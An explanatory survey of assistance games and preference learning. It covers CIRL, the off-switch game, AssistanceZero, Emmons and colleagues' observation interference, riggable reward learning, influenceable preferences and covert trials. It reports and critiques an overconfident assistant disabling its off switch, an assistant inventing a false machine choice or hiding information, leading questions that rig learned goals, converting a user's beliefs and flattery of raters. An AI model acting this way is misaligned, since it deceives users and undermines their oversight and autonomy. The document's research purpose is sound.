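*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modelled the user and the assistant as two players on the same side. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. The original name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out what they are trying to achieve. That method assumes the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching, which rules out teaching. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee might explain each step and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does.

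The game consists of:

- a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a set of possible intents θ
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the user's action a_H, the assistant's action a_R and the intent, and which both players receive
- starting probabilities for the states and intents, which both players know
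- a discount factor for later rewards.

At the start, the user learns θ and the assistant doesn't. In each round, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The assistant can base its actions on everything it has seen.

Because the assistant and the user share a reward, both can have reason to exchange information, even if the reward function has no separate terms for asking or teaching. The assistant benefits from asking a question when the answer would help the user enough to justify the trouble of getting it. The user benefits from explaining something when the better help that results is worth the effort. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* describes a similar effect in practice. It trained two agents together, only one of which knew the task, and they learned to seek information, share it and answer questions.

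Suppose that in the shared-folder example, adding "and delete them" to the request lowers the user's utility by 0.5. A user who wants the files archived has no reason to add anything, because the assistant would archive them anyway. A user who wants them deleted gains 6 by saying so. If both players understand this, a plain "clear out" means "archive", and the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9.5 = 9.85, compared with 9 if the assistant asks every user.

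### What the reduction to one agent solves

When two players have different information, finding their best pair of strategies is extremely hard in general. The known methods take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Assistance games are easier because only the user has private information, and it consists only of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any such game is equivalent to a problem with one decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ either. In each round:

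1. The coordinator gives the user a rule that assigns an action to every possible intent, and gives the assistant an action.
2. The user applies the rule to their real intent and acts.
3. The coordinator sees the action and updates the belief about θ by Bayes' rule.

This is a partially observable Markov decision process, the kind of model Boutilier used to plan a whole conversation, so at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state, the user's intent and the assistant's belief. Once the assistant has updated its belief, it can discard the earlier conversation.

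The reduced problem can still be far too large to solve. With 10 possible user actions and 20 possible intents, the coordinator has 10²⁰ rules to choose from in each round. The reduction also assumes that the players agreed on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality.

A misunderstanding about which convention is in use can be disastrous. In the folder example, the players could instead agree that a plain "clear out" means "delete" and that users who want archiving will say so. The expected utility would then be 9.65, which is also higher than the expected utility of asking. But if the user follows the first convention and the assistant follows the second, the assistant deletes the files of every user who wanted them archived, and the expected utility falls to 0.7 × (−90) + 0.3 × 9.5 = −60.15.

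### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a user who needs office supplies. The user first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

The robot's best choice depends on m, the average value of θ under its belief. Making 90 paperclips has an expected value of 90m, and making 50 of each is always worth 50. The robot should therefore make only paperclips if m is above 5/9, only staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

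A user who acts as if alone makes whichever item they prefer. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) and one of each is worth 1, so this user makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. Two staples therefore tell the robot only that θ is below 0.5. Its average becomes 0.25, and it makes 90 staples. That is a poor result for a user who barely prefers staples, with θ = 0.49:

| User makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
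|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By giving up 0.02 on their own items, this user gains 4.1 from the robot's.

The same comparison gives the best choice for every user. Making two paperclips leads to a total of 92θ, two staples to 92(1 − θ), and one of each to 51. Two staples are best when 92(1 − θ) is above 51, so when θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Two paperclips are best when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these points, the user should make one of each. The robot then estimates θ at 0.5 and makes 50 of each, so neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

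About 11% of users fall in this middle range, and teaching raises their total by 2.5 on average. Over all users, the average total rises from 69 to 69.27. If the robot knew θ exactly, the average would be 69.28, so a single well-chosen demonstration provides nearly all the information the robot needs.

In this example, the robot doesn't have to know that the user is teaching. If it assumes that the user is acting as if alone, it infers from the user's choice of one of each that θ is exactly 0.5, and still makes 50 of each.

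The team also simulated a user steering a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. When the user acted as if alone, the user went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. In the team's illustration, a user who was trying to teach visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, robots that had watched a teaching user later performed better on their own than robots that had watched a user acting as if alone. The experiment did not test real people, and they may not know which demonstration would help most.

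### Learning while working

Both of these examples separate a teaching phase from a working phase. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) argues that an assistant can do better if one process covers both. In the paper's example, a robot has to bake a pie for a user who is busy elsewhere, and it doesn't know whether the user wants apple, blueberry or cherry. If the robot had to finish learning before it started work, it could only wait or guess, but by planning for both together it can make the dough now, since every pie needs it, and ask about the filling later.

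Combining the two also avoids unnecessary questions. In another version, the robot may find worms in the apples, and it doesn't know whether the user wants the bad ones in the compost or the bin. If it asked before starting, the answer would usually be of no use. It can wait and ask only if it finds worms.

In the shared folder, the assistant could ask "archive or delete?" and, while it waits, list the old projects and check which files colleagues are still editing. Both tasks are useful whatever the user replies. This makes better use of the wait, but it doesn't help colleagues who need the folder cleared immediately. The advantage is also smaller when the user is available only at the start, because the assistant then has to ask about the worms before it knows whether there are any.

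### Letting the user stop the assistant

An assistance game can also give an assistant a reason to let its user stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot with a plan and three options. The robot can carry out the plan without letting the user prevent it, propose the plan and wait while the user decides whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

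Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. If the robot waits and the user always decides correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The difference of 4 is the value of the information in the user's decision. As in Good's theorem, waiting for a user who never errs can't lower expected utility, and raises it whenever the plan could be either good or bad.

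This depends on the user's decision reflecting what the plan is worth. If the switch stopped half of all plans at random, waiting would be worth only 2.

Users also make mistakes. If the user decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e,

which is less than 4 when e is above one third. In that case the robot should act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

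Their more general result covers a robot whose belief about the plan's worth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′ measures how quickly the user becomes more likely to allow a plan as its worth increases, and P(C) is the probability that the user overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and the user's decisions follow the plan's worth more closely. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the user overruled it at random.

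The value of waiting also depends on the kind of mistake the user makes. If the user approves every plan without reading it, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once. In the Claude Code experiment, testers missed about 86% of the dangerous commands. If a user missed that share of bad plans but never blocked a good one, waiting would be worth 8 − 0.2 × 0.86 × 20, or about 4.6. Waiting would then be better than acting at once only if asking lowered utility by less than about 0.6, a loss the off-switch game does not include.

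### A confident assistant stops deferring

The usual objection to this argument is that an assistant loses its reason to defer as it becomes more certain. With the same payoffs and a user who errs 5% of the time, the robot should wait only if it is less than about 97.4% sure that the plan is good. If it is 99% sure, it should wait only for a user who errs less than 2% of the time. A robot that is completely certain should not wait for anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates the problem as a robot having less incentive to let the user switch it off when it is too certain of what the user wants and considers the user irrational.

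One reply is that the robot should act without deferring if its confidence is justified. When 99% of such plans are good, acting at once is worth 9.7 on average, while waiting for the user, who errs 5% of the time, is worth about 9.4. The danger is unjustified confidence, because a robot that is 99% sure when only 80% of such plans are good will still act, and will get 4 on average instead of the 7.4 it would have got by waiting.

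Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore ask designers to represent uncertainty accurately. A robot that doubts everything knows too little about the user's wishes to pick a useful plan to propose. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty made it defer more readily but also made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

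They also point out that an assistant can know what the user wants without knowing all the relevant facts. For example, it may be certain that the user wants old files deleted, while the user has just heard that the company's lawyers need them. The assistant still has a reason to defer, provided it allows for facts it doesn't have.

These replies explain why a well-calibrated assistant would defer, but a badly calibrated one would still act. Language models' stated probabilities are not reliable enough to rule that out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note as a gap that the robot in their game can learn only from the user's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more elsewhere and then decide for itself. Developers who want users to be able to stop an assistant therefore need a switch that works whatever the assistant calculates.

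### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier studies had solved games with fewer than 20. In it, a person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant can move around, place blocks and break them. Each correct change to the building earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. The assistant can't ask questions, so it has to learn by watching the person and taking corrections.

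A standard training method, proximal policy optimisation, produced assistants that did almost nothing. Most of the blocks an assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to stop placing them. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level.

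Working with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, while the best version of the standard method built 7%. The simulated person needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

Training an assistant this way requires a realistic model of the user. Models that assumed people build almost perfectly predicted real people's actions poorly and led to the worst assistants. The team chose a model that combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. Building alone, it finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, close to the 80% real people managed.

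The team then tested the assistant with 16 participants. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a program that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation program's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also took significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections, such as when it saw them break one or two wrong blocks and then removed similar ones.

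The study suggests that an assistant can learn a complicated intent from its user's actions without asking anything. But a misplaced block takes one action to remove, so guessing carried little risk.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, training chat assistants the same way. Messages would be the actions, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task was done. REVOIR already applies the idea of an assistance game to conversations, without any training.

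### Learning with guarantees

AssistanceZero works well in tests, but it has no proof of how close it gets to the best possible result. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) presented the first efficient learning methods with such a proof. Their game lasts T rounds. In each round, the user has an intent, which may be new, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both players see the reward, which is between 0 and 1.

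They compare the players' total with that of the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight. The user's strategy assigns an action to each intent, and the assistant's assigns a response to each user action. The measure is called assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward earned).

With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average reward per round therefore approaches at least 63% of the best pair's. Halving any shortfall from that level takes up to 16 times as many rounds, but only four times as many if the players start with a shared code that links sequences of user actions to assistant strategies.

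The 63% figure comes from the difficulty of searching all pairs of user and assistant strategies. With only ten intents, five user actions and five responses, there are about 30 billion pairs. An assistant's strategy lists one response for each user action, and the user picks the action whose response best serves their intent. Adding a response to the list helps less when the list already contains good ones. For problems with this property, known methods can efficiently find a solution worth at least 63% of the best one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share in assistance games unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same.

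A guarantee of 63% of the best result may be of little use when mistakes do great harm. Rescaling the folder's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 turns −90 into 0 and 10 into 1. 63% of the best result is then 0.63, which is about −27 on the original scale and far worse than the 8.2 from archiving without asking. The methods may do much better than their guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that they will.

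The guarantee also requires the user to follow a prescribed algorithm. The user must keep to one code long enough for the assistant to learn it, and must rarely switch codes. The assistant also needs to see the reward after every round, and a user who says nothing does not provide it.

### When the user doesn't know the rules

Most people who write "clear out the old files" have no idea that a plain request might count as a signal. Suppose that only a fraction k of users know the convention that anyone who wants deletion will say so. After a plain request, the probability that the user wants archiving is

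0.7 / (1 − 0.3k).

If asking lowers utility by 1, the assistant should ask unless this probability is above 5/6, which requires k above about 53%. If the assistant relies on the convention when no user knows it, it archives everything and gets 8.2 instead of the 9 it would get by asking.

An assistant can work from a realistic model of what users do even when they don't deliberately teach it. Laidlaw and colleagues told their participants nothing about the assistants, and AssistanceZero still helped them. It was trained for a fixed model of human behaviour, so it didn't need to agree on a strategy with the participants.

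The assistant can also arrange situations in which ordinary behaviour reveals more about what the user wants. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a person walking through a maze to a target that the assistant doesn't know. Before the person sets off, the assistant decides which doors to unlock. If every route starts with the same corridor, the person's first steps reveal little, but a different layout can make people with different targets go different ways. In simulations, assistants that chose the layouts learned the person's goals much better than assistants that watched in a single fixed maze. The person only has to respond to the maze, and doesn't have to do so perfectly. But an assistant that leaves a useful door locked to learn something makes the person's journey longer, so the information has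 to be worth the extra distance.

The standard game also assumes that users know their own intent. *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, by one of the researchers behind the assistive multi-armed bandit, calls this assumption "very weird", since people often can't tell whether they will like durian, a strong-smelling fruit, until they have tried it. A user who is still finding out what they want can't teach it to the assistant. A user who sees only part of what the assistant does also can't give useful corrections, and that case needs a different game.

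Finally, a shared folder has several users, who may want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) shows that people may then gain by misleading the assistant. If the assistant lets everyone vote on whether to archive or delete the files, nobody can gain by voting against their real preference. With a third option, such as handing the files to another team, someone whose favourite has no chance may do better by voting for their second choice. The paper uses a theorem from voting theory to show that this problem is general. When the assistant's later actions matter much more than the demonstrations, the only deterministic rules that give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do either limit the outcome to two options or let one person decide.

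People have less incentive to mislead if each demonstration affects them immediately. In a version of the game where people take turns choosing an option and receive its payoff at once, anyone who pretends to prefer another option gets a worse payoff that turn.

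## When learning what users want misleads or changes them

Users can gain by misleading an assistant, and an assistant can have a reason to mislead its user, even when both share one reward function. An assistant may learn more by showing the user something false, and a question can shape the preference it asks about. The calculations so far have left out both effects, because they treated questions and trials as ways to learn the intent θ without changing the user's beliefs or wishes.

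### Showing the user less

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistance games in which each player sees only part of the world. For example, a user who reads an assistant's summary of a web search hasn't seen the pages it summarizes.

In their terms, an action interferes with the user's observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the user a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing anything else about the world. For example, a list of the files in a folder is more informative than the number of files, because anyone with the list can count them. An assistant that sends only the number when it could just as easily send the list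 is interfering.

Some interference is helpful. Suppose a user lists the available versions of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics processors. The assistant knows which versions work with the user's other software but can only remove versions from the list, so it should remove the incompatible ones. Each removal hides an available version, but a user who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies for the user and assistant without interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole strategy instead of single actions. This extends the theorem that free information cannot lower expected utility from one decision-maker to two cooperating players.

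### A false choice of machines

Another of their examples is harder to defend. A user picks one of two machines on a computing cluster. A machine may use graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs may come from Intel or AMD. The user cares a lot about GPU or CPU and a little about the brand, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later, the assistant picks a machine for another of the user's jobs. The right machine is worth 1 for the first job and 10 for the second, and the wrong one is worth 0.

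If both machines on offer have CPUs, the user picks the brand they like, and the assistant learns nothing about GPUs. But the assistant can change the display so that one of the machines appears to have GPUs. The user then picks the type they prefer, and the assistant knows what to choose for the second job. Suppose that the assistant initially thinks either preference equally likely in each case, and that a question lowers utility by c:

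| The assistant | First job | Second job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the real machines | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Shows a false choice | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Shows the real machines and asks | 1 | 10 | 11 − c |

The false choice is the best option only under two assumptions. One is that users pick whatever looks best at the moment, which Emmons and colleagues call acting naively. A user who thought ahead could pick the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs", regardless of brand. This code would also be worth 10.5 on average, and the display would be honest, but the user and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand.

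The other premise is that the user can't tell the assistant what they prefer. Letting the assistant send messages to the user doesn't help, since the user already has the information the assistant lacks. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both can send messages, there is always a best pair of strategies in which the user acts naively and assumes the assistant is honest, and the assistant never interferes.

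In this theorem, messages take no time or effort, and the other player always understands them. Emmons and colleagues point out that real users need time and effort to read an assistant's messages, and that the two may misunderstand each other. In the cluster case, they accept that asking is reasonable for a single decision, but say it would be cumbersome if the assistant had many to make.

The table shows that asking is better than the false choice whenever it lowers utility by less than 0.5. Having many decisions to make doesn't clearly favour the false choice either. If the user's preference for GPUs is stable, one answer covers every later job, but if it changes from job to job, the assistant needs a new false choice for each job and loses 0.5 each time.

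Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because users who know the assistant's strategy can still form accurate beliefs, only less certain ones. But in practice, a user who sees a GPU machine that doesn't exist, and doesn't know the assistant might invent one, believes something false. The assistant wouldn't need to keep its strategy secret in this example, because a user who knew the choice might be false would still do best to pick the type they prefer. They would get it if the choice were real and lose nothing by trying if it weren't.

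### A summary that beats the full page

An assistant may also have a reason to withhold information from users who make mistakes. For example, a user has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual page shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so a user who reads it can expect the better setting to be worth 4 on average.

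The user makes mistakes according to the model that Jeon and colleagues use, with β = 1, so mistakes are more common when the options are close in value:

| The user reads | Value of the better setting | Chance of choosing it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 on average | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Full page, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Full page, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |

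The full page averages 3.86, slightly less than the summary, because it reveals when the choice hardly matters, and the user in the model then chooses carelessly.

This supports putting a short recommendation first, but it is a weak reason to hide the full page. The gain is less than 2%, and it depends on how the user makes mistakes. When β is below about 0.77, the full page is better. At β = 0.5, for example, the full page yields 3.71 and the summary yields 3.52, so the summary doesn't help the users who make the most mistakes. If the user instead picks the wrong setting at a constant rate e, whatever the stakes, both yield 4(1 − e).

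Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long page is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include the page's length. If it did, the summary would have a larger advantage. Even so, the assistant could show the summary with a link to the page. Emmons and colleagues similarly suggest that assistants could make clear when they are withholding information and let users override that choice.

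The team also simulated a user choosing among five products, where the assistant could hide some of them. The assistant knew one relevant fact about two of the products that the user didn't know. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, effectively making the choice for the user. With more careful users, hiding too many products lost information that only the user had. When the assistant knew nothing extra, each additional hidden product made the result worse.

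### Answers that depend on the question

Even an honest question can affect what the assistant learns, because people often construct a preference while answering. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews two decades of evidence for this. The classic experiments are by Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They showed students pairs of bets such as these:

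- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Somebody who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. They rated their preferences just as strong when they later reversed them as when they didn't, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

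Those bets were imaginary, but 14 other students who played for real money still reversed about 56% of their choices of the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to a form of anchoring, in which people start from the amount they could win when they name a price but have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

According to Slovic, economists who set out to discredit the finding ended up confirming it. Later experiments eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw their results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Users rarely get that kind of practice with an assistant's questions. The effect also appears outside gambling. When asked to choose between two road-safety programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled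 in the value that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, again found that people's attitudes to risk reverse with the method of asking.

An assistant that books flights could run into the same problem. If it asks "The direct flight or the cheaper one?", it may conclude that the user cares most about avoiding layovers, but if it asks the same user "How much extra would you pay for a direct flight?", it may conclude that they care most about money.

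These experiments show that answers depend on the form of the question, but not that the question changes people permanently. The effect can also be useful. *DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool built on a language model, shows users ways a text could vary, on the theory that someone may only realise they want a warmer or more direct message once they see the option. Slovic quotes earlier work that compares people who design such questions to architects rather than archaeologists, because they help build the preference instead of uncovering it.

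### Learning that an agent can steer

If the form of a question affects the answer, an assistant can choose the question whose answer gives it the highest score. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the higher reward by asking the mother.

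They define two conditions that rule out different amounts of steering:

- Learning is **unriggable** if the average of the goals the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever the agent does.
- Learning is **uninfluenceable** if the goal depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change.

Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides both which colour it plays and whether its goal is for white or black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap which goal goes with heads and which with tails, but it can't swap the colours. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not it swaps them, so the learning is unriggable. But if it does swap them, its goal will always be for its own side to lose, which is much easier than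 winning.

Riggable learning can also lead an agent to ask a question when it already knows the answer, or to avoid asking because it knows the answer. In a simulation of the career example, the agent moved around a small grid and lost 0.1 points for each step. When it already knew that the mother would say "banker", it still went to ask her before collecting the banker's reward, because only her answer could make that reward count in full. The detour lowered its score from 9.9 to 9.5. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and took the banker's reward. The agent valued this at 4.9, since it still gave each career a probability of one half. The true value was −0.1 if judged by the career the parents would have recommended, and going straight for the doctor's reward would have been worth 0.9.

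In the shared folder example, the right action scores 10 whether the user wants the files archived or deleted, so the assistant gains nothing by steering the user's answer. But suppose archiving takes enough work to lower its score to 7. An assistant that treats whatever the user says as what the user wants would then gain 3 each time it asked, "You don't need these any more, do you?" and led a user who would have said "archive" to say "delete" instead.

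An assistant that uses Bayes' rule gains nothing from leading questions if it accounts for people's tendency to agree with them, because it treats the agreement as weak evidence of what the user already wanted. This reasoning assumes that the user had an intent before the question. When a person chooses one of two bets but puts a higher price on the other, it isn't clear which answer the assistant should discount.

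Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Whatever the agent actually does, it pursues the goal it would have learned by following some fixed policy. They compare this to telling an agent to pursue the goal that somebody would have written down in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but the note no longer affects its goal. For the folder, the fixed policy could be to ask a neutral question, but the assistant would then have to estimate what the user would have said. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. The designers would therefore have to settle most of it in advance, which is hard to reconcile with learning from users' corrections.

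### Wishes that change under influence

A user's wishes can also change permanently. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that the sequence of intents in their game is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the assistant's actions can change θ, and the same action may be good according to one version of the user and bad according to another.

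In one of their examples, Bob has an assistant that can show him conspiracy theories. He now rates seeing them at −100, but he would rate it at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. An assistant that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 the first time and gains 100 each time after that, so it converts Bob if it plans three or more steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which version of the user should count. These are four of them:

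| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The assistant changes the user into someone easier to please, as with Bob |
| The user at the end | Earlier objections don't count at all |
| The user at the start | The assistant holds the user to wishes they have outgrown |
| Every version the user could become | Often the assistant can only do nothing |

They compare the second rule to training language models on human feedback. People judge an answer after reading it, so a model can get better ratings by flattering or persuading them. The third rule can fail even if the user's mind doesn't change at the start. Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into it and keep him there.

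Under the fourth rule, the assistant may influence the user only if every version of the user rates the result at least as highly as what would happen if the assistant did nothing. Carroll and colleagues call such behaviour unambiguously desirable. The rule prohibits converting Bob, but in many settings it prohibits all other influence too. Shortening the assistant's planning horizon doesn't reliably prevent unwanted influence, since a recommender that looks only one step ahead may still choose clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no rule avoids both allowing unwanted influence and prohibiting too much, but add that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

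There is some evidence that trying something changes whether people want it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. But talking to it made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had asked for a person. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

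Some of this may be ordinary learning, as people discovered that the AI was better than they had expected. Either way, if an assistant had given these people AI support to find out whether they wanted it, the trial itself would have made them more likely to say yes.

### Trials the user doesn't know about

A trial is covert if the user doesn't know that the assistant is testing them. The assistant may say something false, or it may just not mention the test, as when it sends the weekly summary in a new layout to see how the user reacts.

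Suppose the recycle-bin trial has the same payoffs as before, and the assistant is 90% sure the user wants the files deleted. If restoring always works and a fraction q of the users who wanted to keep their files object, the trial is worth 9.8q, compared with 9 for asking. An honest message, "I've put the files in the bin", might get an objection from 85% of those users, making the trial worth 8.33. A false message, "I've permanently deleted the files", might alarm 95% of them into objecting, which would raise the trial's value to 9.31.

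The case for covert trials is that people react differently when they know nothing is at stake, and their more natural reaction may be more informative. Defenders can add that asking openly can also influence the answer, as Lichtenstein and Slovic showed, and that every guess an assistant makes is a small experiment that nobody expects it to announce.

The main objection is the lack of consent. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), a paper on automated accounts in social experiments, argues that researchers deceive people because those people would behave differently if they knew, so deception bypasses their autonomy unless they have agreed to it. Psychologists allow deception when the benefits justify it and participants eventually learn the truth. In surveys, researchers and participants considered outright deception less acceptable than leaving something out, which favours the unannounced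 layout over the false message. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) treats misrepresenting the value of a person's options as a moral failure of assistance, and both the false message and the invented GPU machine do that.

The false message is also a poor choice because it gains only 0.31 over asking. If the fright of thinking the files are lost lowers utility by a further 4 for those who object, the average loss is 0.38, which cancels the gain. Even without the fright, a user who finds out the message was false may start checking everything the assistant reports. If each check lowers utility by 0.2, two checks are enough to cancel the gain.

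Defenders can reply that users could agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen, which respects their autonomy and keeps the tests a surprise. Advance consent works for the machines on the cluster, where knowing about the false choices wouldn't change what the user picks. It works less well for the folder, because a user who knows that "permanently deleted" may be a test has less reason to object. Warning users about deception can also reduce their trust. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) reports an experiment with external displays on vehicles, which signal to other road users. Telling participants that the display might deceive them lowered their trust in it, whether or not it actually deceived them.

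Another defence is that a covert trial is acceptable if the user would approve of it once they knew, but critics can answer that the trial may have produced the approval. Bob would approve of his conversion afterwards, and some people who had asked for a human listener became more willing to choose an AI. Asking for approval beforehand avoids this problem, but the answer may depend on how the assistant describes the trial. Slovic reports that the philosopher Douglas MacLean has a similar worry about informed consent in medicine. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to construct their consent, and should do so consciously and without dominating them.

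A stricter test is whether the user would approve of the trial both before and after it. This resembles Carroll and colleagues' fourth rule but considers only two versions of the user. The new layout for the weekly summary would probably pass, but the false report of a deletion probably wouldn't, since users who wanted the files could fairly say the assistant should have asked.

Asking the user's permission often lowers utility so little that the assistant doesn't need to experiment in secret. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) discusses the proposal that an assistant may suggest new ways of acting for the user as long as it asks first. If asking permission to try the new layout lowers utility by 1, the trial is worthwhile when at least three more summaries follow, compared with at least two if the assistant doesn't ask.

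## Whether current assistants ask too little or too much

Current assistants often don't ask questions, even ones that would take the user little effort to answer. In tests published in 2026, they skipped many questions whose answers would have changed what they did. They also asked about things that the user had already told them or that made no difference, so the same assistant can ask both too little and too much.

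### Why counting questions is not enough

An assistant over-asks when it asks a question whose answer is worth less than the question costs. It under-asks when it acts although an answer would have been worth its cost. The number of questions reveals neither. Suppose that half of the users who want a shared folder cleared have left a note in it saying "archive". An answer from them is worth nothing. The other half have left no note, so the assistant is only 70% sure that they want archiving, and an answer is worth 1.8. If asking lowers utility by 1, three assistants compare like this:

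| The assistant asks | Requests that lead to a question | Average gain over never asking |
|---|---|---|
| Only if there is no note | 50% | 0.4 |
| Only if there is a note | 50% | −0.5 |
| Always | 100% | −0.1 |

An assistant that asks only when there is a note asks too much on half of the requests and too little on the other half. It asks at the same rate as the best assistant in the table.

Some recent tests therefore check whether an assistant asks at the right time. Huang and colleagues tested their method, CLEAT, on a mix of vague and complete instructions. It asked about 86% of the vague ones, and its decision to ask or not was right for 84% of all instructions. Other methods that asked at similar rates varied widely in how often that decision was right. But this measure counts every mistake equally, whether the unasked question would have prevented a deletion or settled a folder's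 name.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports what share of an agent's questions were about the right thing, and what share were also helpful in moving the agent forward. Both measures cover only the questions the agent asked, so an agent that asked one good question and skipped ten others could get a perfect score.

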